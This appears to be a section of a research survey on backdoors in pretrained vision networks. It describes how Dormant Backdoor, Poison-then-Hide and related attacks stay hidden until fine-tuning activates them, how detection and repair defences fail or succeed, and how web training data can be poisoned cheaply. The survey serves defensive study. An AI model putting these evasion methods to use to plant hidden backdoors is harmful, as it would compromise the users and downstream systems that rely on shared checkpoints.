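Hibernated Backdoor, which Ning, Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the user's weight updates instead of trying to avoid them. Let $L_{\text{trigger}}$ be the loss for giving triggered pictures the attacker's class, and $L_{\text{clean}}$ the user's loss on clean pictures. One small training step on clean data changes the first loss by about

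$$\Delta L_{\text{trigger}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{trigger}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}}$$

Clean training doesn't affect the trigger if the two gradients are orthogonal, as with a silent unit. But if they point in similar directions, every step that improves accuracy on clean pictures also makes the trigger work better. According to Jin and colleagues, Hibernated Backdoor prepares the weights so that the two gradients align, by increasing their mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

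The attacker has to know roughly what the user's gradients will be, and therefore needs data similar to the user's. Jin and colleagues also tested the attack under full fine-tuning. When the user fine-tuned a CIFAR-10-pretrained ResNet-18 on SVHN, the ASR rose from 11.65% to 53.81%. On RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes, it rose only from 6.96% to 12.30% with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. With CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, it stayed at about 2%, the rate expected by chance.

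### A backdoor behind a fragile cover

Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, presented Deferred Backdoor, an attack that relies on networks recovering behaviour that earlier training suppressed. The attacker plants an ordinary backdoor, then trains only part of the network to cancel its effect, leaving the backdoor in the other part. The cancellation depends on a balance between the two parts, which the user's fine-tuning can upset. In networks with batch normalisation, fine-tuning also updates the stored means and variances, which can upset the balance even where the weights don't change.

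Shin and Park tested this on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The user continued training on 5,000 clean images that the attacker had not used, with four convolutional layers frozen. The table gives the ASR in percent before and after this training for a BadNets patch and for ISSBA, a nearly invisible trigger that varies by image.

| Network | Trigger | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | TinyImageNet, before | TinyImageNet, after |
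|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNets | 0.07 | 94.07 | 0.46 | 32.70 |
| ResNet-18 | ISSBA | 0.27 | 84.65 | 0.04 | 82.16 |
| VGG-16 | BadNets | 0.04 | 93.23 | 0.18 | 27.00 |
| VGG-16 | ISSBA | 0.60 | 48.54 | 0.12 | 71.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | BadNets | 0.49 | 86.13 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ISSBA | 0.38 | 58.17 | 0.26 | 16.52 |

The backdoor returned in every CIFAR-10 network, but much less reliably on TinyImageNet. There, small changes in the user's training had large and inconsistent effects, so an attacker without control over these details can't rely on the backdoor returning. When the user trained on JPEG-compressed pictures, the BadNets ASR rose to more than 96% in ResNet-18 but fell to zero in VGG-16. In EfficientNet-B0, the patch failed with four layers frozen, but its ASR reached nearly 30% when the user trained all layers.

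The user in these experiments updates a finished CIFAR-10 classifier and keeps its classes, rather than adapting an ImageNet network with a new head. The results therefore apply to someone who downloads a ready-made CIFAR-10 model and trains it a little more.

### Rehearsing the user's training

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attacker who simulates fine-tuning before publishing the checkpoint. The attacker simulates a few training steps on their own pictures and measures how well the trigger works in the resulting network. They then adjust the weights to be published and the trigger together, so that the trigger works after such steps. They also try to keep the fine-tuned network accurate and to make the published network respond to ordinary pictures like a clean one.

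The main experiments used CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, a vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. The attacker used ImageNet, and the user had 16 training images per class from another dataset. The user trained with LoRA, a low-rank method that leaves each downloaded weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns only a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are so narrow that they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. The trigger was a faint pattern that changed pixel values by at most 10 out of 255. The table lists the ASR, in percent, of the backdoor with this trigger and of an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

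| User's dataset | BadNets, before | BadNets, after | Dormant Backdoor, before | Dormant Backdoor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.16 | 4.49 | 0.13 | 99.16 |
| Flowers102 | 99.51 | 20.58 | 0.11 | 99.19 |
| Food101 | 99.83 | 40.15 | 0.61 | 99.63 |
| OxfordPets | 99.40 | 56.98 | 0.12 | 99.58 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.92 | 63.58 | 0.24 | 99.67 |

With the same network and fine-tuning method, the BadNets trigger still worked on 4.49% to 63.58% of pictures, depending on the dataset. In a second test, the attacker prepared the backdoor on half of a dataset's classes and the user trained on the other half. The ASR of BadNets after fine-tuning was much higher in this test, at 68.97% to 98.62%, while that of Dormant Backdoor again rose from under 1% to over 99%.

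LoRA favours the attacker because it leaves all the downloaded weights unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning and found an ASR of 96.50%, with a clean accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 93.83% for LoRA. But this appears to be the second kind of test, in which the attacker has pictures from the user's own dataset, because its LoRA figures match those for Caltech101 with the classes split in half. The user also had only 16 images per class, far less data for overwriting the backdoor than a CIFAR-10 user would have.

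The rehearsal seems to matter more for hiding the backdoor than for preserving it. Without the rehearsal, the ASR on Caltech101 was already 84.95% before fine-tuning, and it was still 94.32% afterwards. Leaving out the requirement to imitate a clean network raised the ASR before fine-tuning to 99.21%. This is puzzling because the requirement, as Li, Wang and colleagues define it, compares the two networks only on ordinary pictures, so it does not directly train the network to ignore the trigger. They do not explain why it has this effect.

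They also do not report their trigger's ASR on a clean network after the same fine-tuning. Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that, for networks fine-tuned from a shared ImageNet checkpoint, faint patterns computed to mislead one network can mislead others that have no backdoor. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the 99% comes from the altered weights.

### Full fine-tuning on a related task

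In Poison-then-Hide, Jin and colleagues' own attack, the attacker also simulates the user's training, but assumes that the user will train every weight. The attacker collects pictures from the kind of task they expect the user to have, including some of the target class. They fine-tune several networks on these pictures and compute a faint trigger that works across all of them. They then train the backbone on the expected task and the backdoor together. Before releasing it, they train it to stop responding to the trigger.

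The experiments covered six datasets and four backbones: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2 (an earlier version of Meta's DINOv3). In the harder tests, the user's images came from a different source than the attacker's. When the user had UC Merced images, the attacker had only RESISC images, and the target class in both datasets was "parking lot". For the tissue images of Camelyon17, Jin and colleagues tested the finished classifier on images from a hospital absent from the user's training data.

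The table gives the flip rate in percent, the strict measure that leaves out target-class images and ordinary mistakes. FAB is an older attack that also simulates fine-tuning and was first developed for language models.

| Attack | UC Merced, ResNet-50 | UC Merced, CLIP | UC Merced, DINOv2 | Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | Camelyon17, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 87.46 | 48.91 | 39.74 | 71.81 | 40.47 |
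| FAB | 17.93 | 0.27 | 5.29 | 58.34 | 23.15 |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 12.33 | 0.02 | 3.38 | 63.26 | 13.94 |
| Latent Backdoor | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 2.49 |

Poison-then-Hide is clearly ahead on UC Merced. Its lead over Hibernated Backdoor with ResNet-50 on Camelyon17 is less certain, because the margins of error there are 12 and 16 points.

Poison-then-Hide has no real advantage in the experiment with the smallest images. After ResNet-18 networks pretrained on CIFAR-10 were adapted to SVHN, the attack success rate (ASR) was 54.10% for Poison-then-Hide, 53.81% for Hibernated Backdoor and 52.33% for FAB. These figures are averages over ten target digits and include images that already show the target digit, so a harmless network would score about 10%. FAB was easy to detect before fine-tuning, with an ASR of 99.94% in the published checkpoint, but Hibernated Backdoor was nearly as well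 hidden as Poison-then-Hide.

A backdoor appears more likely to survive fine-tuning if the backbone is also taught the expected task. Jin and colleagues compared ResNet-50 backbones that had learned the RESISC task to different degrees but had similarly strong backdoors. Backbones that did better on clean RESISC pictures tended to have a higher ASR after the user's fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Jin and colleagues think the trigger then uses the same features as the ordinary task, so clean training is less likely to overwrite them. NeuBA takes the opposite approach and tries to keep the trigger away from anything in the user's data. In Min and colleagues' lightly poisoned networks, triggered and clean target-class pictures shared features, which may also be why those networks were hard to clean.

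Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on its trigger. Random noise and a wave pattern worked well in the poisoned backbone, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect. Triggers computed from a single simulated network were unreliable, but those computed from five gave nearly the full benefit.

The attacker doesn't need much data. An attacker with 3,000 SVHN pictures still achieved an ASR of 55.29% against a user with roughly 600,000. The attack can fail if the user's training set includes the same pictures that the attacker poisoned, with their correct labels. In one ImageNet-to-RESISC test, the flip rate was 99.64% when the user had none of these pictures, 6.40% with three quarters of them and zero with all of them. On SVHN, however, the backdoor survived even though the user's training set included the attacker's pictures, perhaps because they were a small part of it.

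### How much the attacker must know

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that Dormant Backdoor needs no prior knowledge of the user's task, because fine-tuning changes networks in similar ways whatever the data. In contrast, Jin and colleagues (2026) say that their attacker must anticipate both the kind of task and the target class, and they do not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks.

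Jin and colleagues also tested where their attack stops working, using ResNet-18 backbones they had prepared with SVHN digits. When the user trained and tested on SVHN, the flip rate was 45.22%. It fell to 1.07% when the same classifiers were given MNIST's handwritten digits, and to 0.04% when the user trained on MNIST instead. Both datasets have the same ten classes, so the attacker needed pictures that looked like the user's as well as knowledge of the user's classes.

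Dormant Backdoor has had no comparable test. All five of its datasets consist of ordinary colour photographs, which are much closer to ImageNet than handwritten digits are to house numbers. The target was always the first class in the user's dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a concept such as "dog" has similar features in different datasets. That could explain how a backdoor can target a class that also occurs in ImageNet, but not how an attacker with only ImageNet pictures and no knowledge of the task could target whichever flower or dish comes first in the user's list. If the attacker knew that list when choosing the target, the attack needs some of the same knowledge as Poison-then-Hide.

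Neither paper tests the other's attack. In a fair comparison, both attackers would fix the trigger and target class before the user chose a dataset. The user would then train all the weights on full-sized datasets, ranging from pet photographs to tissue images and handwritten digits. The experimenter would report flip rates and also apply each trigger to a clean checkpoint that had received the same training. If Dormant Backdoor's trigger still produced the target class on tissue images and digits, but not in the clean checkpoint, the result would strongly support the claim that the attack needs no knowledge of the task. If it worked only on photographs similar to ImageNet's, the attack would have much the same limits as Poison-then-Hide.

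This disagreement matters less for CIFAR-10. Its ten classes are public and anyone can collect pictures of cats and airplanes, so an attacker who expects the network to be reused for CIFAR-10 already has the knowledge that Poison-then-Hide requires. Whether either backdoor would survive full fine-tuning from ImageNet to 32-pixel images is still untested.

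## Tests of detection and removal

Measuring an attack success rate (ASR) requires the trigger, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Defences therefore look for indirect signs of a backdoor, or change the network in ways that should destroy one. In experiments where researchers planted the backdoor, and so knew the trigger, several defences reduced the ASR of reused networks to a few percent. Others failed, particularly when the user trained only the head, and some backdoors returned after further training on clean data.

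### How the defences work

Wu and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before training, during training, after training, or when the finished classifier is in use. Their benchmark, BackdoorBench, includes 20 attacks and 32 defences. It covers 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four network designs, four datasets and five poisoning rates. They built it because researchers often compared new methods with only a few earlier ones, under settings that differed from paper to paper.

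Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the trigger from the network. Neural Cleanse takes each class $c$ in turn and searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that make the network assign clean images to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; L_c\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $L_c$ is the loss for classifying the altered images as $c$, and the other term penalises large masks. Making a network classify any picture as "airplane" normally takes a large change, but a small patch is enough if the network has a white-square backdoor for that class. A class with an unusually small mask is therefore suspicious.

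Neural Cleanse needs a classification head, so it doesn't work on a backbone alone. DECREE instead searches for a patch that gives all images nearly the same features. The version that Jin and colleagues used flags a backbone if a patch covering less than a tenth of the image can do this.

Pruning removes the parts of the network that seem to belong to the backdoor. Fine-Pruning, which follows from the silent-unit argument, removes the channels that respond least to clean pictures and then fine-tunes the network to restore its accuracy. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes the units that are most sensitive to small changes to the weights.

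Further fine-tuning on clean images relies on the network forgetting the trigger, and many variants are designed to speed up the forgetting. Distillation trains a network to imitate another network's features or outputs on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor won't be copied.

Filters act on the training data. They usually train a network on the suspect images, then flag examples that stand apart from the rest of their class in feature space or that the network learns unusually fast.

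### Seven repairs on TinyImageNet

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, compared several of these methods on networks pretrained on ImageNet. They enlarged TinyImageNet's images to 224 pixels so they could load the pretrained weights into a ResNet-18, then trained it with 10% of the data poisoned. All four backdoors reached an ASR above 99%, so starting from clean weights did not visibly protect the networks at this poisoning rate.

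Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE) uses adversarial examples, which are pictures altered just enough to make a network misclassify them, in place of the triggered pictures that the defender doesn't have. In a clean network, the wrong answers spread fairly evenly over the classes. In backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, more than 40% of adversarial examples were classified as the attacker's target class, and their features resembled those of triggered pictures. PBE therefore makes adversarial examples from clean pictures, trains the network to give them their correct labels, and then fine-tunes it on the unaltered pictures to restore accuracy.

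Another version of PBE works without a clean dataset. It starts from a random sample of the poisoned training data and repairs the network as well as it can. For each training picture, it then compares the class scores $a$ of the original network with the scores $a'$ of the repaired one:

$$S(x) = \frac{a(x)\cdot a'(x)}{\|a(x)\|\,\|a'(x)\|}$$

If the repair hardly changed the scores, $S$ is close to 1 and the picture is probably clean. The pictures with the highest $S$ become the sample for the next round.

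The table gives the ASR after each repair, in percent. Blended mixes a faint image into the whole picture, SIG adds a faint wave pattern to correctly labelled pictures, and WaNet slightly warps the picture. NAD is a distillation method. Every method except the second version of PBE used clean pictures amounting to 5% of the training set. The accuracy column gives averages calculated from the results for the four attacks.

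| Repair | BadNets | Blended | SIG | WaNet | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.89 | 99.70 | 99.74 | 99.92 | 62.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.26 | 1.02 | 42.13 | 77.45 | 58.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 57.42 | 62.17 | 40.68 | 43.70 | 57.4 |
| NAD | 0.85 | 11.55 | 9.60 | 27.79 | 60.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.84 | 3.96 | 4.13 | 34.21 | 61.2 |
| ANP | 3.93 | 0.61 | 4.56 | 16.98 | 61.1 |
| PBE, clean pictures | 1.65 | 1.19 | 4.12 | 5.32 | 62.2 |
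| PBE, no clean pictures | 8.25 | 4.23 | 7.41 | 6.41 | 59.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed the Blended backdoor but had almost no effect on BadNets. By contrast, in Mu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, fine-tuning cut the BadNets attack success rate from 100% to 6.53%. The two experiments differ in dataset, image size and details of the network, so the pretrained weights may not be the reason for the different results. Still, success on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to how well fine-tuning will work elsewhere.

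Neural Cleanse did worst on WaNet, as expected, because a warp has no fixed pattern to reconstruct. PBE with clean pictures did well on all four attacks and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But Mu and colleagues chose the settings for PBE's adversarial examples separately for each attack. A real defender doesn't know which attack to prepare for, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

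### Feature Shift Tuning on pretrained transformers

Min and colleagues had found that fine-tuning often fails when only a small share of the data is poisoned, because triggered pictures then share features with the target class. Their remedy, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), forces those features to change. It gives the network a new random head $w$ and fine-tunes all the weights, with a penalty for resembling the old head $w_{\text{old}}$:

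$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; L(\theta, w) + \alpha\, w\cdot w_{\text{old}}, \qquad \|w\| = \|w_{\text{old}}\|$$

The penalty pushes the new head away from the directions the old one used, so the backbone $\theta$ has to rearrange its features to keep classifying clean pictures correctly. Fixing the length of $w$ prevents the network from lowering the penalty without limit by enlarging the head's weights.

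Min and colleagues tested FST on Swin transformers that started from ImageNet weights. They enlarged the images to 224 pixels and fine-tuned the networks for ten epochs on data of which 0.5% to 5% was poisoned. The defender then had a clean set 5% the size of the training set, or 25 images per class. The table gives percentages averaged over attacks and poisoning rates.

| Repair | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR | TinyImageNet, accuracy | TinyImageNet, ASR |
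|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.44 | 87.40 | 85.22 | 95.41 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 82.96 | 66.24 | 81.25 | 58.47 |
| Natural-gradient fine-tuning | 70.00 | 9.80 | 78.62 | 45.39 |
| New head, full fine-tuning | 80.25 | 0.38 | 80.38 | 1.90 |
| FST | 80.01 | 0.34 | 79.67 | 0.19 |

Feature shift tuning (FST) nearly eliminated the backdoors, but replacing the head and fine-tuning every weight, as users do anyway when they adapt a checkpoint to a new task, worked almost as well. The same procedure worked much less well on Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, where it left an average attack success rate of 52.6%.

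Differences in how the networks learned their backdoors may explain the gap. The transformers had trained on poisoned data for only ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and the simple repair ran for 20 epochs at a rate that started at 0.005. The ResNet-18s had trained on poisoned data for 100 epochs, mostly with an initial rate of 0.1. A backdoor learned in a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate may be easy to overwrite. If so, the result is weak evidence about how well the repair would work on a checkpoint whose provider trained the backdoor in thoroughly.

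Both repairs reduce accuracy by about five points. A user who knows that the ImageNet checkpoint was clean could instead go back to it and fine-tune on the 25 trusted pictures per class, so that the poisoned data would have no influence on the result. Min and colleagues compare FST only with other ways of repairing the poisoned network, so it is unclear whether a repair gives better accuracy than starting again.

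On CIFAR-10, an easier task, FST needed only 50 clean pictures to bring the overall ASR of a ResNet-18 below 2%. It was less dependable on a VGG-19, whose classifier has several layers. Applying the penalty to only the last layer failed, and applying it to every classifier layer left an average ASR of 6.18%, with large differences between attacks.

These experiments also bear on whether a clean checkpoint protects against poisoned data. Of six attacks on TinyImageNet, only BadNets, Blended and SSBA, which all use wrong labels, worked on the pretrained transformers. The other three stayed below 20% ASR. They include both attacks with correct labels, which reached more than 90% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. This fits the idea that good natural features weaken correctly labelled poison. But each TinyImageNet class makes up only 0.5% of the data, which limits how many correctly labelled pictures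 an attacker can poison. The networks and training also differed between the two datasets.

### Filters when only the head is trained

All these repairs require training the whole network, and most also require pictures known to be clean. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang and colleagues consider a user with an untrusted backbone, no pictures beyond an untrusted dataset, and too little memory to train more than a small part of the network.

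They first tested existing filters on their CIFAR-10 example from the first section, in which the STL-10 backbone is clean and a fifth of the target-class images are poisoned. The user trained only a three-layer head. After each filter removed the images it flagged, a new head was trained on the rest. All figures are percentages, and the ASR excludes target-class images.

| Filter | BadNets: poison found | BadNets: clean pictures removed | BadNets: ASR | Blended: poison found | Blended: clean pictures removed | Blended: ASR |
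|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92.21 | – | – | 89.12 |
| STRIP | 6.08 | 6.18 | 87.16 | 6.00 | 5.15 | 83.01 |
| Activation Clustering | 71.92 | 5.61 | 76.02 | 0.00 | 6.86 | 82.48 |
| Spectral Signatures | 49.76 | 37.19 | 59.24 | 64.48 | 36.81 | 39.21 |
| SPECTRE | 22.16 | 37.89 | 74.80 | 29.44 | 37.71 | 68.60 |
| Confusion Training | 0.00 | – | 92.21 | 0.00 | – | 89.12 |
| ASSET | 32.16 | 1.23 | 64.68 | 22.88 | 1.46 | 87.10 |

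STRIP detected poisoned pictures no better than chance, and SPECTRE removed a larger share of the clean pictures than of the poisoned ones. Activation Clustering found nearly three quarters of the 1,250 BadNets pictures, but with roughly 350 remaining, the ASR was still 76%. Confusion Training and ASSET failed even though Zhang and colleagues gave them 1,000 clean pictures that the user in their scenario wouldn't have.

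Filters like Activation Clustering rely on the poisoned pictures forming a separate group in feature space. Training the whole network on poisoned data often creates such a group, because the backbone learns to recognise the trigger. A frozen backbone can't change in this way, and the head only transforms the features it receives, so the poisoned pictures remain mixed with the clean ones. In plots of the features, Zhang and colleagues saw a clear boundary between poisoned and clean pictures after full fine-tuning, but a blurred one or none after training only the head.

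Confusion Training trains the network on the suspect data and, at the same time, on clean pictures with random wrong labels. This should destroy what the network has learned about natural features and leave only the backdoor, so the pictures it still classifies easily are treated as poisoned. The head has too few trainable weights to unlearn the natural features thoroughly, and many clean pictures remain easy to classify.

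Learning speed is no more reliable a sign of poisoning. Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside the pictures whose loss falls fastest and trains the network to forget them. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the head, it learned BadNets pictures about as fast as clean ones, and Blended pictures more slowly. On German traffic signs, the fastest-learned 5% of the data contained no poisoned pictures under either attack. Forgetting those clean pictures cut the classifier's accuracy from about 78% to 38% with BadNets and left the ASR at 62%.

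Zhang and colleagues also tried a form of pruning that needs no images and removes channels whose weights allow unusually large changes in their output. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on poisoned data, these channels tended to respond more to the trigger. But in a backbone that an attacker had altered directly, there was no such relationship, and pruning lowered accuracy and ASR almost together.

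### Starting from a trusted core

T-Core, an alternative from Zhang and colleagues, finds a few pictures and channels that are very likely to be clean and builds the classifier starting from them. This should be easier than finding all the poison, because clean pictures of a class have much in common, whereas triggers can take almost any form.

T-Core begins by selecting about 1% of the pictures in each class. It groups the pictures by their features in several layers of the network and keeps only those that fall in the largest group in every layer, assuming that most pictures in each class are clean. From the pictures it keeps, it chooses those whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer and belong to the same class. The selection contained no poisoned pictures in 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate.

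T-Core then uses Confusion Training in reverse. It adds the pictures that are hardest after this training to the trusted set, because those are almost all clean, while the easiest are a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. When the trusted set had grown to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, it contained at most seven poisoned ones under any of the seven attacks.

The next step sorts the backbone's channels. T-Core first damages the network by training its normalisation layers to raise the error on the user's data. It then gives each channel a strength $m$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts these strengths to recover accuracy on the trusted pictures $D_{\text{sub}}$:

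$$\min_{m}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{sub}}}\; \ell\big(f(g(x;\, m\odot\hat\theta)),\, y\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ denotes the damaged backbone weights. Channels that help the recovery get high strengths, and T-Core classifies the top 90% as trusted. It resets the other 10% to random values and trains these channels together with a new head, which takes far less memory than training the whole backbone.

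During this training, T-Core keeps adding pictures that the new classifier already fits well. Towards the end, it trains a temporary copy on the remaining pictures and adds those whose loss falls least, because networks tend to learn poisoned pictures quickly. It stops when it has added 90% of the data and never uses the rest.

The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent. BadEncoder, the attack described earlier, gives triggered pictures the features of a reference picture. DRUPE is a related attack that hides these features better, and CTRL poisons the backbone's unlabelled pretraining data.

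| Tampered part | Attack | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, T-Core | ASR, before | ASR, T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's data | SIG | 84.72 | 87.31 | 89.10 | 2.54 |
| User's data | Blended | 84.84 | 87.35 | 89.12 | 5.90 |
| Backbone | BadEncoder | 70.57 | 60.65 | 98.93 | 5.22 |
| Backbone | DRUPE | 71.14 | 63.93 | 80.49 | 1.61 |
| Backbone | CTRL | 75.31 | 56.66 | 44.90 | 3.07 |

T-Core reduced the ASR to below 10% in all tests where the attacker had tampered with the data, the backbone, or both (with the same trigger). When only the data was poisoned, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose, because T-Core trains a tenth of the backbone's channels and the undefended user trains none. When the backbone was backdoored, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 7 to 19 points. On a ten-class ImageNet task, two backbones pretrained on poisoned ImageNet pictures lost about ten points of accuracy, and their ASRs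 fell from 36% and 58% to about 1% or less.

Distillation did worse on the BadEncoder backbone, leaving about 50% accuracy and an attack success rate of about 13% even when it had clean data. T-Core's channel filter, also with clean data, reached 66.59% accuracy and an attack success rate of 2.92%.

T-Core's weak point is deciding when to stop accepting data. With the Blended attack, it had accepted 13 poisoned images by the time it reached 90% of the data. At 95% it had accepted 88, and the ASR was 79.38%. A user without the trigger can't see this happen. Stopping earlier is safer but wastes good data. At 80%, the ASR was 2.31%, but accuracy was almost seven points lower.

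T-Core can also fail against an attacker who designs the trigger to defeat its selection of pictures. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who used the user's backbone and data to compute a faint pattern that moves pictures' features towards the target class in several layers. When pixel changes were limited to 4 out of 255, the ASR after T-Core was 5.65%. With a limit of 16, the trusted starting set contained 38 poisoned pictures and the ASR was 92.52%. An attacker could easily get the backbone if it is a popular checkpoint, because anyone can download those.

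The whole T-Core procedure took 18 minutes and about 5 GB of memory on CIFAR-10. The backbones tested were mostly ResNet-18s pretrained without labels on small images. None was an ordinary supervised ImageNet checkpoint, so T-Core's accuracy on such checkpoints remains unknown.

### Poison-then-Hide against seven defences

Backdoors are harder to defend against when they stay inactive until the user fine-tunes the network. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, their own attack of this kind, using ImageNet-pretrained networks and RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes. None of these tests used small images.

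Neural Cleanse and DECREE found no backdoors in the five ResNet-50 checkpoints as the attacker would publish them. After fine-tuning activated the backdoors, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five networks and DECREE flagged none. In the flagged network, the true target class wasn't among the five most suspicious classes, so the result may have been a coincidence. Both methods look for a small patch, but this trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

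MARTINI reconstructs images containing the trigger and retrains the network to label them correctly. It reduced clean accuracy from 92% to 62% and left the ASR above 99%, presumably because the reconstructed triggers did not resemble the real one.

DeDe rejects suspicious pictures when the classifier is in use. With ResNet-50, it reduced the ASR, the share of triggered pictures that got through and received the attacker's label, from 87.05% to 17.68%, but a random filter that strict would have reduced it nearly as much. DeDe accepted only 21% of the clean pictures and about 18.5% of the triggered ones. The second figure follows from the ASR, because 95.56% of the triggered pictures that DeDe accepted received the attacker's label (17.68/95.56).

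CLIP-Inspector was the clear success. It reconstructs triggers using pictures from outside the user's task, then uses those triggers to repair the network. It was designed for CLIP networks adapted by prompt tuning, which leaves the backbone unchanged, but Jin and colleagues modified it for full fine-tuning. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP networks and reduced the ASR to 2.15%, with a clean accuracy of 95.07%. A classifier without a backdoor would have about the same ASR, because the measure includes target-class pictures, which make up one forty-fifth of the total. The test included no clean networks, so it doesn't show how often CLIP-Inspector would flag one by mistake.

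### When a removed backdoor returns

Jin and colleagues also continued training on clean pictures after three of the repairs: MARTINI, Fine-Pruning and MIMIC. After MARTINI, this restored accuracy to 91.83% but still left an ASR of 81.50%. MIMIC is a distillation method that makes the suspect backbone imitate a reference backbone, which was either a clean one or a pruned copy of the suspect. The table gives the ASR (%) on RESISC for Fine-Pruning and MIMIC with ResNet-50.

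| Repair | Applied to | Right after repair | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | published checkpoint | 0.01 | 87.05 |
| Fine-Pruning | published checkpoint | 0.16 | 60.46 |
| Fine-Pruning | fine-tuned network | 20.13 | 47.63 |
| MIMIC, clean reference | published checkpoint | 0.33 | 19.93 |
| MIMIC, clean reference | fine-tuned network | 0.33 | 6.70 |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | published checkpoint | 3.80 | 47.49 |
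| MIMIC, pruned reference | fine-tuned network | 2.89 | 25.06 |

Pruning the least active fifth of channels in each late convolutional layer reduced the fine-tuned network's accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%, which is too low for any user to accept. Further clean training, the obvious remedy, restored accuracy to 92.38% but more than doubled the ASR. Because removing the channels badly damaged the ordinary task, they can't have been reserved for the backdoor. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' view that their trigger uses the same features as the task, in which case retraining those features would strengthen both.

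MIMIC worked best with a truly clean reference backbone, but a user who has one can use it instead of the suspect one. With the pruned reference, which is more realistic, a quarter to a half of triggered pictures received the attacker's label after further training. The margins of error are large, at 18 and 25 points.

An ASR can also be suspiciously low. The 0.33% after MIMIC is well below the 2% or so that an accurate RESISC classifier with no backdoor would score, so the repaired network must have misclassified most triggered pictures of the target class. The published checkpoints have low ASRs because nobody had yet trained them to classify RESISC. In the fine-tuned networks, distillation had probably changed the features so much that the old head no longer fitted them. Such a network has both a low ASR and low accuracy, and only retraining shows whether the trigger still has an effect.

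Min and colleagues saw a similar return with simpler backdoors. On German traffic signs, giving the network a new head and fine-tuning it lowered the ASR at first, but the ASR rose again as clean training went on. It stayed low with FST. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*, also report that ordinary fine-tuning after pruning can bring a backdoor back. They found that units in backdoored CIFAR-10 networks receive larger gradients than units in clean ones. Their method sets the most suspicious weights to zero and then fine-tunes with a penalty on large gradients, so that the remaining backdoor units change less:

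$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\|\nabla L\|$$

A low ASR and normal accuracy right after a repair show that one trigger no longer works on the network as it is now. That may be enough for someone who deploys the network immediately and never trains it again. But it doesn't show that the weights have lost the backdoor, and it is weak evidence for anyone who will fine-tune the network or pass it on.

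A stronger test would repeat the user's clean training after the repair and measure the flip rate at several points during that training. A clean backbone should go through the same repair and training as a control, since a computed trigger may have some effect even without a backdoor. The repaired CLIP networks would be good to test this way, since CLIP-Inspector's result of 2.15% was measured before any further training.

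## Evidence from the distribution of real checkpoints

Security researchers have repeatedly found malicious models on public hubs, but the attacks described below work through program code, not the network's weights. None involved a deliberate backdoor in an ImageNet checkpoint. The closest real case is an accidental trigger, which a public network apparently learned from hundreds of similar birthday cake pictures.

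### From the training data to the user's computer

A checkpoint can change at any step between the training images and the user's program. The publisher hashes the file only after training, so the hash can reveal later changes but not earlier ones.

| Stage | Who could alter the checkpoint | Would the publisher's hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | anyone who supplies, hosts or labels the pictures | no |
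| Training | the provider's staff, or an intruder on their machines | no |
| Hosting | the account's owner, the hub's staff, or anyone with stolen credentials | only if the user got the hash from somewhere else |
| Download | anyone who controls the connection or a mirror site | yes |
| Local cache | any person or program that can write to the folder | only if the user checks the file again |

Web collections are the easiest data to tamper with, because the people who compile them often publish only links to the pictures. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, cite an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of such a collection for $10 by buying expired web domains. Poisoning 0.1% would cost about $10,000. In their own experiments, poisoning 0.01% gave a CLIP network with a ResNet-50 backbone an attack success rate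 (ASR) of 100% on ImageNet test images. Test images that already belonged to the target class could account for only about 0.1 percentage points of that.

ImageNet offers less of an opening, since the contest pictures have not changed since 2012 and most people train on a fixed copy.

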